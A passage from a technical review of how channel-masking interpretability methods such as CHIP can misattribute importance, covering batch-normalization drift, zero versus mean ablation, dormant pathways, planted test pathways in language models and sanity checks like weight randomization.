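and is silent on every natural input of either class. The experimenter tries to turn a class-B state into a class-A state by adding the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The state (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network duly chooses A. This looks like confirmation that the added difference carries the class. But the entire score of 0.5 comes from the hidden unit that no natural member of class A ever activates.

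An intervention can also seem harmless until something else changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and an extra signal from the context. When the signal is 0.5, the altered state still gives A. When it is 0.9, the altered state gives C, which the intact network would not choose at that value. They point out that finding every such case would mean testing every possible context. For a channel mask, the image is part of the context, so a mask that has no effect on a hundred zebra photographs may still change the network's answer on the next one.

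### What random closure does to the next layer

Some of the effects of masking are predictable without knowing what any channel represents. A filter in the next layer multiplies each incoming activation aₖ by a weight wₖ and adds up the products. (These are the network's own weights, not the importance weights that CHIP fits.) With random gates dₖ, the sum becomes

S = Σₖ dₖwₖaₖ

Suppose each channel stays open independently with probability p. Each gate then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). On a given image the weights and activations are fixed, so

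mean of S = p Σₖ wₖaₖ

variance of S = p(1 − p) Σₖ wₖ²aₖ²

Masking therefore shrinks the sum on average and makes it vary from mask to mask, whereas the intact network gives a single sum for each image.

For example, suppose 100 channels each contribute 0.3 and another 100 each contribute −0.2. The intact sum is 10. With half the channels closed at random, the sum has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 1.8. Suppose the filter then subtracts a constant of 6 and sets negative results to zero. It outputs 4 in the intact network. In the masked networks, its output is above zero in fewer than 30% of cases and averages only about 0.3. Closing half the channels removes more than 90% of the average output because the mask shrinks the sum but not the constant.

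CHIP's sampler works differently, because it first draws how many channels to leave open. The mean of S is still half the intact sum, but before any proximity weighting the variance becomes

(1/6) Σₖ wₖ²aₖ² + (1/12)(Σₖ wₖaₖ)²

In the example, this gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 instead of 1.8. The second term reflects the changing number of open channels. With independent gates, the random variation becomes small relative to the sum when many channels contribute similar amounts, but CHIP's second term stays proportional to the sum at any layer width.

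### Stored averages that no longer fit

Many networks add a step called batch normalization, which keeps the values entering a layer in a standard range. Once training is over, the step computes

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of x that the network accumulated during training, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a sum normally has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a typical value of 10 comes out as 0 before the learned constants apply. If masking halves the sum to 5, it comes out as −2.5, which would be rare on real photographs. A ReLU after this step may then silence the unit on almost every image.

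The original VGG16 has no batch normalization, so the problem there comes only from the fixed constants in each filter. Inception-V3 and the ResNets that Shah and colleagues tested do use batch normalization.

Research on dropout shows how much batch normalization's stored averages can matter. Dropout usually multiplies the activations it keeps by 1/p, where p is the fraction kept. This preserves the mean but changes the variance. *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows that an activation with mean c and variance v has variance (c² + v)/p − c² under dropout. If c and v are both 1 and dropout turns off half the units, the variance is 3. Batch normalization stores that value and keeps using it when dropout is off and the true variance is 1.

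To test whether this mismatch caused errors, they ran the training images through the trained networks again with dropout off, updating only the stored averages. The networks sorted photographs into 100 classes and had been trained with half the units dropped directly before a batch normalization step. The error rate fell from 32.45% to 26.57% for PreResNet and from 31.45% to 26.98% for DenseNet. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*, had already improved accuracy by updating the stored variances in much the same way.

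The improvement was much smaller when a convolution came between dropout and normalization, which is closer to the position of CHIP's gates. PreResNet's error fell from 25.50% to 25.20%. But this probably understates the problem for CHIP. Its gates don't scale up the open channels to compensate for the closed ones, so both the mean and the variance move away from the stored values.

*EagleEye* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to CHIP's situation. It studies pruning, the permanent removal of filters to make a network smaller. The researchers pruned MobileNet V1, a trained image classifier, in many different ways. They measured each pruned network's accuracy with the original stored averages, and again after recalculating the averages on a small part of the training set. They then compared both results with the accuracy each network reached after further training. The table gives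 the rank correlations, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Computation remaining after pruning | Original averages | Recalculated averages |
|---|---|---|
| Varied at random | 0.025 | 0.850 |
| 75% | −0.030 | 0.829 |
| 62.5% | 0.395 | 0.644 |
| 50% | 0.127 | 0.803 |

In three of the four rows, accuracy measured with the original averages barely predicted which pruned networks would turn out well. Both measurements used the same networks with the same filters missing, so the outdated averages must explain most of the difference between the two results.

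Accuracy after further training doesn't measure reliance, because the retrained network may use its remaining filters differently. But the result shows that the immediate drop in accuracy after removing filters can be a poor measure of what the network has lost. A surrogate fitted to such drops could give a channel a large weight because masking it shifts the activations in later layers away from their stored averages. Recalculating the averages for every mask would reduce this effect, but each masked network would then use different constants from the intact network.

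### Zero against the mean

Some replacement values change a channel's activation more than others. If a channel's activation has mean m and standard deviation s across images, the average squared change is

- s² if the experimenter substitutes the mean;
- 2s² if the experimenter substitutes the channel's value on another random image (resampling);
- s² + m² if the experimenter substitutes zero.

Which of these is largest depends on the channel. For example, one channel might have an activation of 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, while another always stays close to 10.

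| Channel | Mean | Resampled value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 10 on a tenth of images, otherwise 0 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Mean 10, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 2 | 101 |

For the usually silent channel, zero is almost as close to the natural values as the mean is. Zero also leaves the activation unchanged on nine images in ten, while the mean sets it to 1 on every image, a value the channel never takes naturally. For the steady channel, zero changes the activation far more than the other fill-in values do.

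This may explain a surprising result in Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They replaced growing numbers of channels with either their means or zero in an 11-layer convolutional network that classified small photographs, and found that using the means did significantly more damage. The network used ReLU throughout, so many of these channels probably output zero on most images. The result supports Cui and colleagues' choice of zero, at least against the common assumption that the mean always does less damage. But it concerns total damage, so it doesn't show whether the two replacements rank individual channels in the same order.

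Morcos and colleagues also tested whether dropout during training prepares a network for missing units. They trained small fully connected networks to recognise handwritten digits, dropping 10%, 20% or 30% of the units. Removing units from the trained networks reduced accuracy only a little up to the share dropped in training. Beyond that share, accuracy fell quickly in networks that had memorised random labels. It fell less in networks trained on the correct labels, and by about the same amount whatever the dropout rate.

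So dropout gives some protection against masking, but reliably only up to the rate used in training. CHIP's masks close half of a layer on average before weighting, and some close nearly all of it. McGrath and colleagues also note that zeroing usually takes a network outside its natural distribution unless it was trained with some form of dropout for whole layers. VGG16 was trained without dropout on the channels that CHIP masks.

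### How much the choice changes importance scores

Li and Janson compared six replacement values for the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John prompts. For each component and replacement, they measured the loss gap, which is how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model. One replacement, counterfactual ablation, takes the component's value from the same prompt with the names changed at random. This removes the information about the names but keeps most other details consistent. They consider it the best of the earlier methods for measuring deletion without spoofing.

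| Replacement value | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Best constant's loss gap as a share of this one (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Value on another random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over prompts with changed names | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Best constant (optimal ablation) | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, replacing activations with zero moved the predictions about nine times as far as replacing them with the best constant, and using the mean moved them about three times as far. The best constant by definition moves predictions the least of any replacement chosen without regard to the input, so the informative part is the size of the difference. The fill-in value also changed how the components ranked, and the ranking from zeroing agreed only moderately with the counterfactual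 one.

Resampling did worse than the mean on the second measure, although every resampled value is one the component naturally produces. McGrath and colleagues favour resampling for that reason, and point out that it averages the effects of many replacements, whereas mean ablation measures the effect of replacing with one average value. But a value that is natural for one prompt can be wrong for another, and resampling also tends to move the component's output further from its original value.

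These are components of a language model, so the figures may not apply to VGG16's channels. If the typical head or block in GPT-2 has a large constant part, zeroing it will do much more damage than zeroing a channel that is inactive on most photographs. Counterfactual ablation isn't a perfect standard either, because the altered prompt still gives the component some information about the original one.

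Other studies of language models found that the replacement value mattered less for the most important components. When Bair and colleagues replaced the five top-ranked mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B with their means, accuracy on school-level word problems fell by 36.3 points. Replacing them with zero lowered it by 40.6 points, but the difference was smaller than the variation between their test samples. Accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 1 point either way. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked first of 24 groups of components whether values were set to zero, replaced with their means or swapped between prompts, although the effect sizes differed.

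These results are compatible with Li and Janson's, because a component with a very large effect can stay at the top while many others change rank. They also don't hold everywhere. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that mean ablation often distinguished only weakly between groups of attention heads in reasoning models, and uses zeroing instead. Zeroing a head removes both its constant part and its variation between inputs, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If the constant part separates the groups, the two methods will identify different groups as important.

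### Evidence from image networks

Studies of channels in image networks use different replacement values. Morcos and colleagues used zero, and Ghorbani and Zou used the mean. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) also used the mean, to test whether certain channels help the network recognise objects at different sizes. Differences in results between such studies could therefore come from the replacement values as well as the networks.

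Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested what mean ablation measures in several image classifiers, using whole blocks of computation rather than single channels. Replacing a block's output with its mean could do damage because the network loses what the block computed, or because any disturbance of that size at that point would.

To separate these causes, Kousar and Zia took the change that mean ablation makes to a block's output and shuffled it across channels. The shuffled change has the same size and enters the network at the same place, but no longer matches what the block computed. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, it reduced the accuracy of the smallest MambaVision model by almost the same amount as the real ablation. Averaged over blocks, the two reductions differed by at most about 0.04 percentage points, and the two methods'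 rankings of the blocks correlated at 0.83.

This is partly because removing one block from this model does only 0.34 points of damage on average, which leaves little room for a difference. In DeiT-Small, a classifier built only from attention blocks, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one, so the control can detect the loss of what a block computed. Still, the MambaVision result shows that two different interventions can agree because both measure how sensitive the network is to any disturbance at that point. Agreement between filling masked channels with zero and filling them with the mean would therefore be only weak evidence that CHIP's weights show what the network relies on.

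The results were different when Kousar and Zia removed every block of one type together. The damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing each block alone, and shuffled changes to the same blocks compounded much less. Removing many blocks together thus revealed something about what they compute that single removals had missed. This supports CHIP's practice of closing many channels at once, although a linear surrogate can't represent the compounding.

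## Whether a masked network reaches its answer by the same internal route

Removing many parts of a network at once shows what those parts compute only if the remaining parts keep working as before. Closing channels can break this condition by activating later units that were inactive on the photograph when all channels were open. In the zebra network, closing the stripe channel activated such units without changing the answer.

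The closest evidence on whether this happens in trained networks comes from studies of pruned image classifiers, partly hidden photographs, and altered internal states in language models.

### Pruned networks that keep their output

Some researchers use pruning to find the neurons that matter for an image. They look for a small set that still gives the same output when they set all the other neurons to zero, and they call this set a critical pathway. One such method, distillation guided routing, could remove about 87% of VGG16's neurons without changing the prediction.

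Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that such a pathway may not be the one the intact network used. Suppose three channels have activations a₁ = 2, a₂ = 2 and a₃ = 3, and two later units compute

b₁ = ReLU(a₁)

b₂ = ReLU(a₂ − a₃)

The score is b₁ + b₂. In the intact network, b₂ outputs 0, so the whole score of 2 comes from a₁ through b₁. Keeping only a₁ and b₁ preserves the score. Keeping only a₂ and b₂ also preserves it, because b₂ rises to 2 when a₃ is removed. Both pathways contain two neurons, so a search that checks only size and output may return either.

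Khakzar and colleagues call a neuron dead on an image if its activation is zero. They argue that a dead neuron contributes nothing to the output, because zeroing it has no effect whichever other neurons are also zeroed, so its Shapley value is zero. They therefore consider a pathway artificial if it includes neurons that were dead on the original image and became active only because of pruning.

To show that the pruning objective allows this, they built an algorithm that looks for such pathways on purpose:

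1. Multiply each neuron's activation by its gradient and take the absolute value. This score estimates how much the output would change if the neuron alone went to zero.
2. Remove the neurons with the lowest scores, but spare any neuron whose score is exactly zero.
3. Recalculate the scores in the pruned network, and repeat until few enough neurons remain.

Without the exception in the second step, dead neurons would be removed first, since their scores are zero. Sparing them lets them become active as the neurons that kept them inactive are removed.

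Khakzar and colleagues ran this algorithm on VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, keeping 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons it kept had been dead on the original photograph. They designed the algorithm to fail, so this figure shows that the objective permits keeping dead neurons, not that pruning usually does so.

The result for distillation guided routing is more relevant to ordinary practice. This method gives every neuron an adjustable gate and pushes the gates towards zero with an L1 penalty. When all the gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been dead. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways diverged further from the originally active neurons. So a search seems to stay closer to the intact network's route when it starts from the intact network.

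Khakzar and colleagues instead choose neurons by their contribution in the intact network. One version uses the score from the first step above, but calculates it only once. The other applies integrated gradients to the neurons' activations, starting from zero. Both versions give dead neurons a contribution of zero, so any cut-off above zero excludes them from the pathway. To study a pathway on its own, they then hold all the other neurons at their original values for that image instead of zeroing them, so dead neurons stay inactive.

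The absence of dead neurons follows from the definition, so it isn't evidence that the alternative finds the right neurons. To test that, Khakzar and colleagues generated pictures that strongly excite the network when only 2% of its neurons are available. For a photograph of figs, the contribution-based pathways produced recognisable figs, while most of the pruning-based ones produced something like noise. They also used the pathways to rank pixels and evaluated the rankings with Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. On small photographs, the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 0.574 with integrated gradients on neurons and 0.741 with integrated gradients on pixels. These results make the pathways more plausible, but they are only indirect evidence about the neurons, because they come from pictures and pixel rankings.

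### How random masks can wake silent units

Quite the same error can't occur in the layer CHIP masks, because its gates act on activations that earlier layers have already computed. Closing one channel doesn't change any other channel in that layer, so a channel that is inactive on an image stays inactive under every mask. Masking can activate inactive units only in later layers, but that is enough to distort the weights. In the three-channel example, a linear fit to masks that close each channel half the time gives a₂ an effect of 1, although closing a₂ in the intact network changes nothing. If the masks close each channel only 10% of the time, the effect is 0.2.

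How often random masks activate a silent later unit depends on how strongly the other channels suppress it. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 0.29 from each of 100 channels and −0.30 from each of another 100, so that the sum is −1 and the unit is silent. If each channel is closed independently with probability one half, the sum has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.1, and it is positive under about 40% of masks. With a tenth of the channels closed, it is positive under about 24% of masks.

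If the positive contributions are instead 0.20 each, the intact sum is −10, and closing half the channels makes it positive under only about 0.3% of masks. Random masks therefore mostly turn on inactive units whose inputs nearly cancel. If VGG16 has few such units on a typical photograph, this kind of rerouting will have little effect on CHIP's weights.

### Image maps that reroute the prediction

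Even a network with no closed channels can reach its usual answer by an unusual route if the input is strange enough. Zhang and McMillan (*Beyond Output Faithfulness*, 2025) studied this with importance maps for pixels. Researchers often test such a map by its insertion score. They start from a blank image, reveal the pixels from most to least important, and average the probability of the class over the steps. A high score shows that the top-ranked pixels are sufficient for the prediction.

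Zhang and McMillan wrote an optimiser that maximises this score directly. It adjusts a series of nested masks that blend the photograph with a plain background, then averages the masks into a map. These maps had the highest insertion scores in the comparison but were broken into small, scattered patches.

To find out whether the predictions still depended on the original channels, they first identified channels that support the prediction on the unaltered photograph. In the last block of convolutional layers, they zeroed whichever channel lowered the class probability most, then the next such channel with the first still closed, and so on until the probability had fallen to half its original value. They then measured each map's insertion score again with the same channels closed throughout. Their ratio is

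ρ = insertion score with those channels closed / insertion score with all channels open

If ρ is 0.4, the map keeps 40% of its score without the channels that supported the original prediction. A ratio near 1 means the score on the partly revealed images hardly depends on those channels. The table gives the results on 3,000 ImageNet photographs for the unconstrained optimiser and four other methods. Extremal Perturbation optimises a smooth mask, and RISE averages the class probability over random pixel masks.

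| Map | Insertion, VGG16 | ρ, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | ρ, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimiser | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Optimiser with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.473 | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.408 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |

Across all the compared methods with reasonable insertion scores, the ratio ranged from about 0.36 to 0.46. When Zhang and McMillan closed the same number of channels at random in VGG16, every method kept nearly its whole score, with an average ratio of about 0.995, so the number of closed channels doesn't explain the drop. The gap between the unconstrained optimiser and the other methods also held across three layers of VGG16 and three stopping points. In each of the nine combinations, the optimiser's ratio was at least 0.25 above the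 next highest.

Their remedy, ClipGrad, keeps the network unchanged and blocks any optimisation step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original photograph. This lowered the ratio to the level of the other methods but also removed much of the extra insertion score.

A second test illustrates the rerouting. Zhang and McMillan gave the optimiser a completely black image and had it target each of the 999 classes that the network didn't already predict. The optimiser could only blend black with one other plain colour, but it could vary the blend from pixel to pixel, so the mask could form a pattern of its own. VGG16 predicted the target class in 94.7% of cases and ResNet50 in 97.1%. With ClipGrad, both figures were 0.1%.

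### What the ratio can show about channel masks

We can't tell from the ratio whether masking channels gives misleading results, because Zhang and McMillan chose the supporting channels by zeroing them. In the earlier two-channel network, where the second term is normally inactive, their procedure would pick a₂ first, even though zeroing a₂ does damage only by activating that term. The same could happen in VGG16's fully connected layers.

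The objection is much weaker for ResNet50, where the masks zeroed a channel's pooled activation just before the final weighted sum. In this additive case, masking can't distort the logits, but it also isn't needed.

The ratio also uses probabilities, which change little when a channel is lost if one class is far ahead. The optimiser maximises the logit of the class, so its images may give that class a larger lead. That could raise ρ even if the original channels contributed as much as before. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the optimised images also moved the activations in VGG16's last block much further from their original values than any other method's images. The mean squared difference was 3.6, compared with at most about 1.2 for the other methods.

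A low ratio doesn't rule out rerouting. One weaker variant of ClipGrad had a ratio of 0.424 on VGG16, close to those of Grad-CAM and the other standard methods, yet it produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time. Zhang and McMillan recommend reading the tests together, and they present their measures as a way to rank methods, without a threshold that would certify any of them. They acknowledge that zeroing can create unnatural states, but they used it because mean replacement sometimes gave ratios above 1.

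For CHIP, the most interesting row in the table may be RISE, the most similar method there. RISE also draws masks at random and learns importance from the outputs, but it masks pixels instead of channels. Its ratios were the lowest in the table on both networks. So a method can learn from many strange inputs and still produce a ranking that makes the network use its original channels. However, the test covers only images revealed in RISE's final order, not the random images from which RISE learned that order.

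### Dormant pathways

Researchers often use activation patching to test what a part of a language model's internal state represents. They run the model on one prompt, replace that part with the corresponding part from another prompt, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. The replaced part can be a single direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer by activating a dormant pathway. A network with three internal values, x, y and z, shows how. On natural inputs, x and y are both 1 for one kind of input and both −1 for the other, while z is always 0. The output is

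x + 2z

The output doesn't use y, and z never changes on natural inputs. Suppose an experimenter takes an input of the second kind and, along the direction that mixes y and z equally, patches in the value from an input of the first kind. The sum y + z must rise from −1 to 1, so the patch adds 1 to both y and z. The state changes from (−1, −1, 0) to (−1, 0, 1), and the output changes from −1 to 1, which is the output for an input of the first kind.

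The network reads the distinction from x, which the patch left at −1, although the experiment appears to show that the network stores it in the mixture of y and z. The patch worked because y, which is disconnected from the output, supplied the information about the input, and z, which is normally dormant, passed it on. Makelov and colleagues ask what further evidence would show that a patched direction is the one the model uses, but they don't conclude that patching is unsuitable for interpretability.

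In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad. It also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so a method that searches for illusions can reject explanations that its own proponents would accept. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how those researchers trained and evaluated their patches. Wu and colleagues credit the original examples with advancing the field, and they don't deny that a patch can work through a dormant pathway. The disagreement that matters for masked networks is how often this happens when nobody has built the network to allow it.

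### Planting pathways to test the tests

To create cases with known answers, the researchers behind *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* added hidden pathways to four trained language models: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. An added unit computes

ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the state entering a later layer, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly larger than u·x on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit therefore outputs zero on every benchmark prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. If an experimenter pushes the state far enough along u, the unit fires and affects the answer.

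The tasks were to choose a verb form that agrees with a subject and to choose between "he" and "she". For each intervention that produced the intended answer, the researchers switched off the planted pathways and checked whether the answer flipped. If it did, the intervention had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

There were four types of planted pathway. The first adds new units that are normally silent. The second drives one existing neuron beyond its natural range, and the third does the same to 64 existing neurons. In all three, at least some individual neurons behave unusually. The fourth spreads the signal over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

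The proposed test examines the MLP neurons in the layers after the intervention. For each neuron, the researchers record the range of activations at the final word position on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention but clamp each neuron to its range, working layer by layer so that each layer receives already clamped inputs. For example, if a neuron naturally stays between 0 and 3 and the intervention drives it to 9, they set it to 3.

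The test score is how much of its lead the chosen answer loses after clamping, divided by the typical lead on natural prompts. For example, if an answer leads by 4 after the intervention and by 1 after clamping, and the typical natural lead is 3, the score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1. A high score means the answer depends on neurons behaving in ways they don't when the model gives that answer naturally. A departure from natural behavior that has no effect on later layers scores zero.

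The researchers compared this test with two measures of how unnatural the altered state is. One is its distance to the nearest natural state, and the other is its distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest. The table reports AUROC, the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

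| Test | Some neurons outside their range | All neurons within their range |
|---|---|---|
| Either distance measure | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Correcting unusual combinations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

An intervention's distance from natural activations was often worse than guessing for identifying whether it worked through a planted pathway or the model's own mechanism. Interventions that used the planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural activations, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger it, while the model's own mechanism needed a larger one. So a small departure from natural activations isn't evidence that the network used its normal route.

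Clamping worked well when individual neurons left their natural ranges, but its scores there partly reflect how the test was built. A planted silent unit has a natural range of exactly zero, so clamping switches it off, and the researchers label successes using almost the same operation. They therefore call these cases a sanity check.

No test in the study was reliable when every neuron stayed within its range. For clamping, the 0.94 comes from GPT-2 on verb agreement, and no other combination of model and task exceeded 0.70. Results improved on the larger models when the researchers first moved the activations in each later layer towards natural combinations. The AUROC was then 0.73 to 0.85 for the Pythia models and 0.85 for Qwen on verb agreement, but on pronouns it was only 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2.

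### How often unmodified models take another route

The planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often such pathways occur naturally, so the researchers also applied clamping to models without them. They counted the successful interventions with a test score above 1, which means the unusual neuron activity supplied more than a typical natural lead.

For full patches and other standard interventions, this was true of at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and of none in Qwen. In a separate check on models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes in which single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% of those in which none did. Routes through unusual combinations of neuron values could therefore be common without being counted.

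The researchers also tried to provoke wrong-mechanism successes with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that gives the intended answer when patched. They excluded the direction the search had already found in the unmodified model, along with one or more of the main directions in which natural states vary. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction excluded, the search still succeeded on roughly a quarter to a third of examples, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes scored above 1. The genuine signal probably extends over more directions than the search excluded, which fits Wu and colleagues' argument against treating such successes as illusions.

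In Qwen, by contrast, about 30% of the successes on verb agreement had a score above 1 with one or four main directions excluded (49 of 154 and 47 of 155). All of these came from patches at the last word of the prompt, and they involved normally active neurons that the patch drove out of range, not dormant units. The researchers describe these cases only as candidates, partly because later layers can compensate for clamping, which makes the estimated dependence less reliable.

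### Random masks compared with optimised ones

The largest effects in these studies appear when an optimiser searches for a particular output. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways involved neurons outside their natural range, 81% to 100% of the successes found by distributed alignment search ran mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers reduced that share from nearly 100% to under 5%, much as ClipGrad reduced ρ in the image classifiers. But when the researchers also barred the search from the genuine directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes on the pronoun task still depended on the planted pathways.

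CHIP draws its masks without using the output, so the selection doesn't favour hidden pathways. This is a good reason to expect less rerouting than in the optimised examples, and neither the 69% from greedy pruning nor the ρ of about 0.8 is a reasonable estimate for CHIP.

A large enough change can also trigger a hidden pathway without optimisation having found it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* also trained directions on the unmodified models, which had no planted pathways, then applied them to models that did, at up to four times the directions' normal strength. In the three larger models, planted pathways of the same kinds supplied most of the lead in 31% to 63% of the resulting successes on the pronoun task. CHIP's masks also make large changes, though the planted pathways were deliberately easy to trigger, with thresholds only just above the natural range.

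Random sampling doesn't guarantee that the effects of rerouting cancel out either. In the three-channel example, b₂ becomes active only when a₃ is closed and a₂ is open. The extra score therefore appears only when a₂ is open, so the fit raises a₂'s importance however many masks the experimenter draws. Averaging would help only if the units that masking activates when a channel is open raised the score about as often as they lowered it.

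The success rates from patching also cover fewer cases than CHIP's data. A patch counts only if it produces the intended answer, and a pruned pathway only if it preserves the output. CHIP fits all its masked runs, including those in which the class probability has collapsed. If masking activates a unit that suppresses "zebra", that unit therefore affects CHIP's weights as much as one that supports "zebra", but a study of successful predictions would miss it.

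The hardest case in the planted-pathway experiments may be the most relevant to channel masks. CHIP's masks mostly combine values that are individually ordinary. The masks also tend to shrink the sums that reach the next layer, so later units may often stay within their natural ranges too. If so, the masked network could take another route without any single unit's value looking unusual.

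## Checks that would separate reliance from artefact

If a masked network can take a different route while every unit looks normal, no single measurement will show whether a channel's weight reflects reliance, so researchers need several checks with different weaknesses. Cui and colleagues report none of the six below for CHIP. In the table, an artefact is a weight that comes from the fitting procedure or from masked states rather than from the network's use of the channel on natural images.

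| Check | If the network relies on the channel | If the weight is an artefact | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refit with randomized weights | The pattern of weights changes | Much the same pattern returns | Artefacts that depend on the trained weights |
| 2. Predict new masks at other masking rates | Predictions hold as masks get lighter | Predictions fail close to the intact network | Artefacts that light masks also cause |
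| 3. Close channels one at a time | The output drops, unless another channel substitutes | The output doesn't drop and nothing substitutes | Damage that comes from the zero itself |
| 4. Change the fill-in value and recalibrate normalization | The drop and the ranking roughly hold | The drop shrinks or vanishes | Sensitivity to any disturbance at that point |
| 5. Clamp later units to their natural range | Most of the effect survives | Most of the effect disappears | Unusual combinations of ordinary values |
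| 6. Compare image pairs | The output follows the channel | The channel changes and the output doesn't | Other channels that change at the same time |

### Randomized weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed the first check, for maps of important pixels, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working down from the output layer, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. If a map hardly changes in either case, it can't explain what the network learned.

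Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the weight randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps whatever the weights, and those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. With two other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Their signed values, however, stopped correlating with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, so inspecting the maps by eye is not enough.

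For CHIP, the most useful version randomizes only the layers after the masked one. Each channel's activation on every image then stays the same, and only the later layers' use of the channels changes. The nearest published result is from *SUNY* (2023), which explains VGG16 through its filters. Its maps changed a great deal under randomization, but the paper illustrates this with only one photograph.

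Some of CHIP's pattern may well return even with random upper layers. If those layers gave a class the same probability under every mask, the missing constant would still produce small positive weights for active channels. The trained network's weights therefore need a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how to get one by repeating the whole analysis on B randomized networks and checking how extreme the trained network's result is among them. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 randomized networks are enough to get below 0.05.

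Cui and colleagues' frog comparison would be a good statistic for this test. If, in networks with random upper layers, the two frog classes still share more important channels than tree frog and zebra do, the overlap comes from the activations and doesn't show what the trained layers use.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that pure noise gets an excellent score on randomization tests, because two random maps have nothing in common. They also show that random upper layers preserve much of the structure in the activations they receive. Suppose two equally large groups of channels feed a unit with random weights, and the activations in one group are at least ten times those in the other. The chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. When they randomized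 VGG16 from layer 12 to the output, the outline of a fish stayed relevant and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant. A faithful explanation should keep some of its structure in such a case. They accept the test as a pass-or-fail check but not as a way to rank methods.

CHIP's saliency maps would have this problem because they multiply the weights by activations that the randomization does not change. Comparing the signed weights themselves is better.

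Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, add that the result of comparing trained and random networks depends on the task. If each image contains one centred object, both networks may yield maps that highlight it, and both maps may be right. They built tasks in which the correct map was known and had to differ between the two networks. In one task, each image showed two photographs side by side, and the object in only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, and the trained network's maps highlighted the correct object. Yona and Greenfeld accept the test's basic principle but suspect that the test is too weak to distinguish between the many existing methods.

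Randomizing the network's weights is too weak a check to settle the dispute about masked networks. A dormant pathway consists of weights that were trained or that training left alone, so randomizing them destroys the pathway along with everything else. CHIP could pass this check even if dormant pathways produced half of its importance weights.

### Control channels

Another check, which complements randomization and takes less compute, is to add inputs that are known to be irrelevant. *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) selects neurons using knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the neurons' activations that have the same correlations with other neurons but no additional information about the output. The method selects a neuron only if it scores higher than its copy, which limits the expected share of false selections. SCOP, a pruning method from 2020, applies the same idea to filters.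 It feeds artificial copies of the feature maps into the next layers alongside the real ones and removes filters whose real maps are no more useful than the copies.

Neither method closes channels at random, and knockoffs computed from ordinary activations can only show which neurons are informative. If two channels always match, these knockoffs can't show which of them the later layers use.

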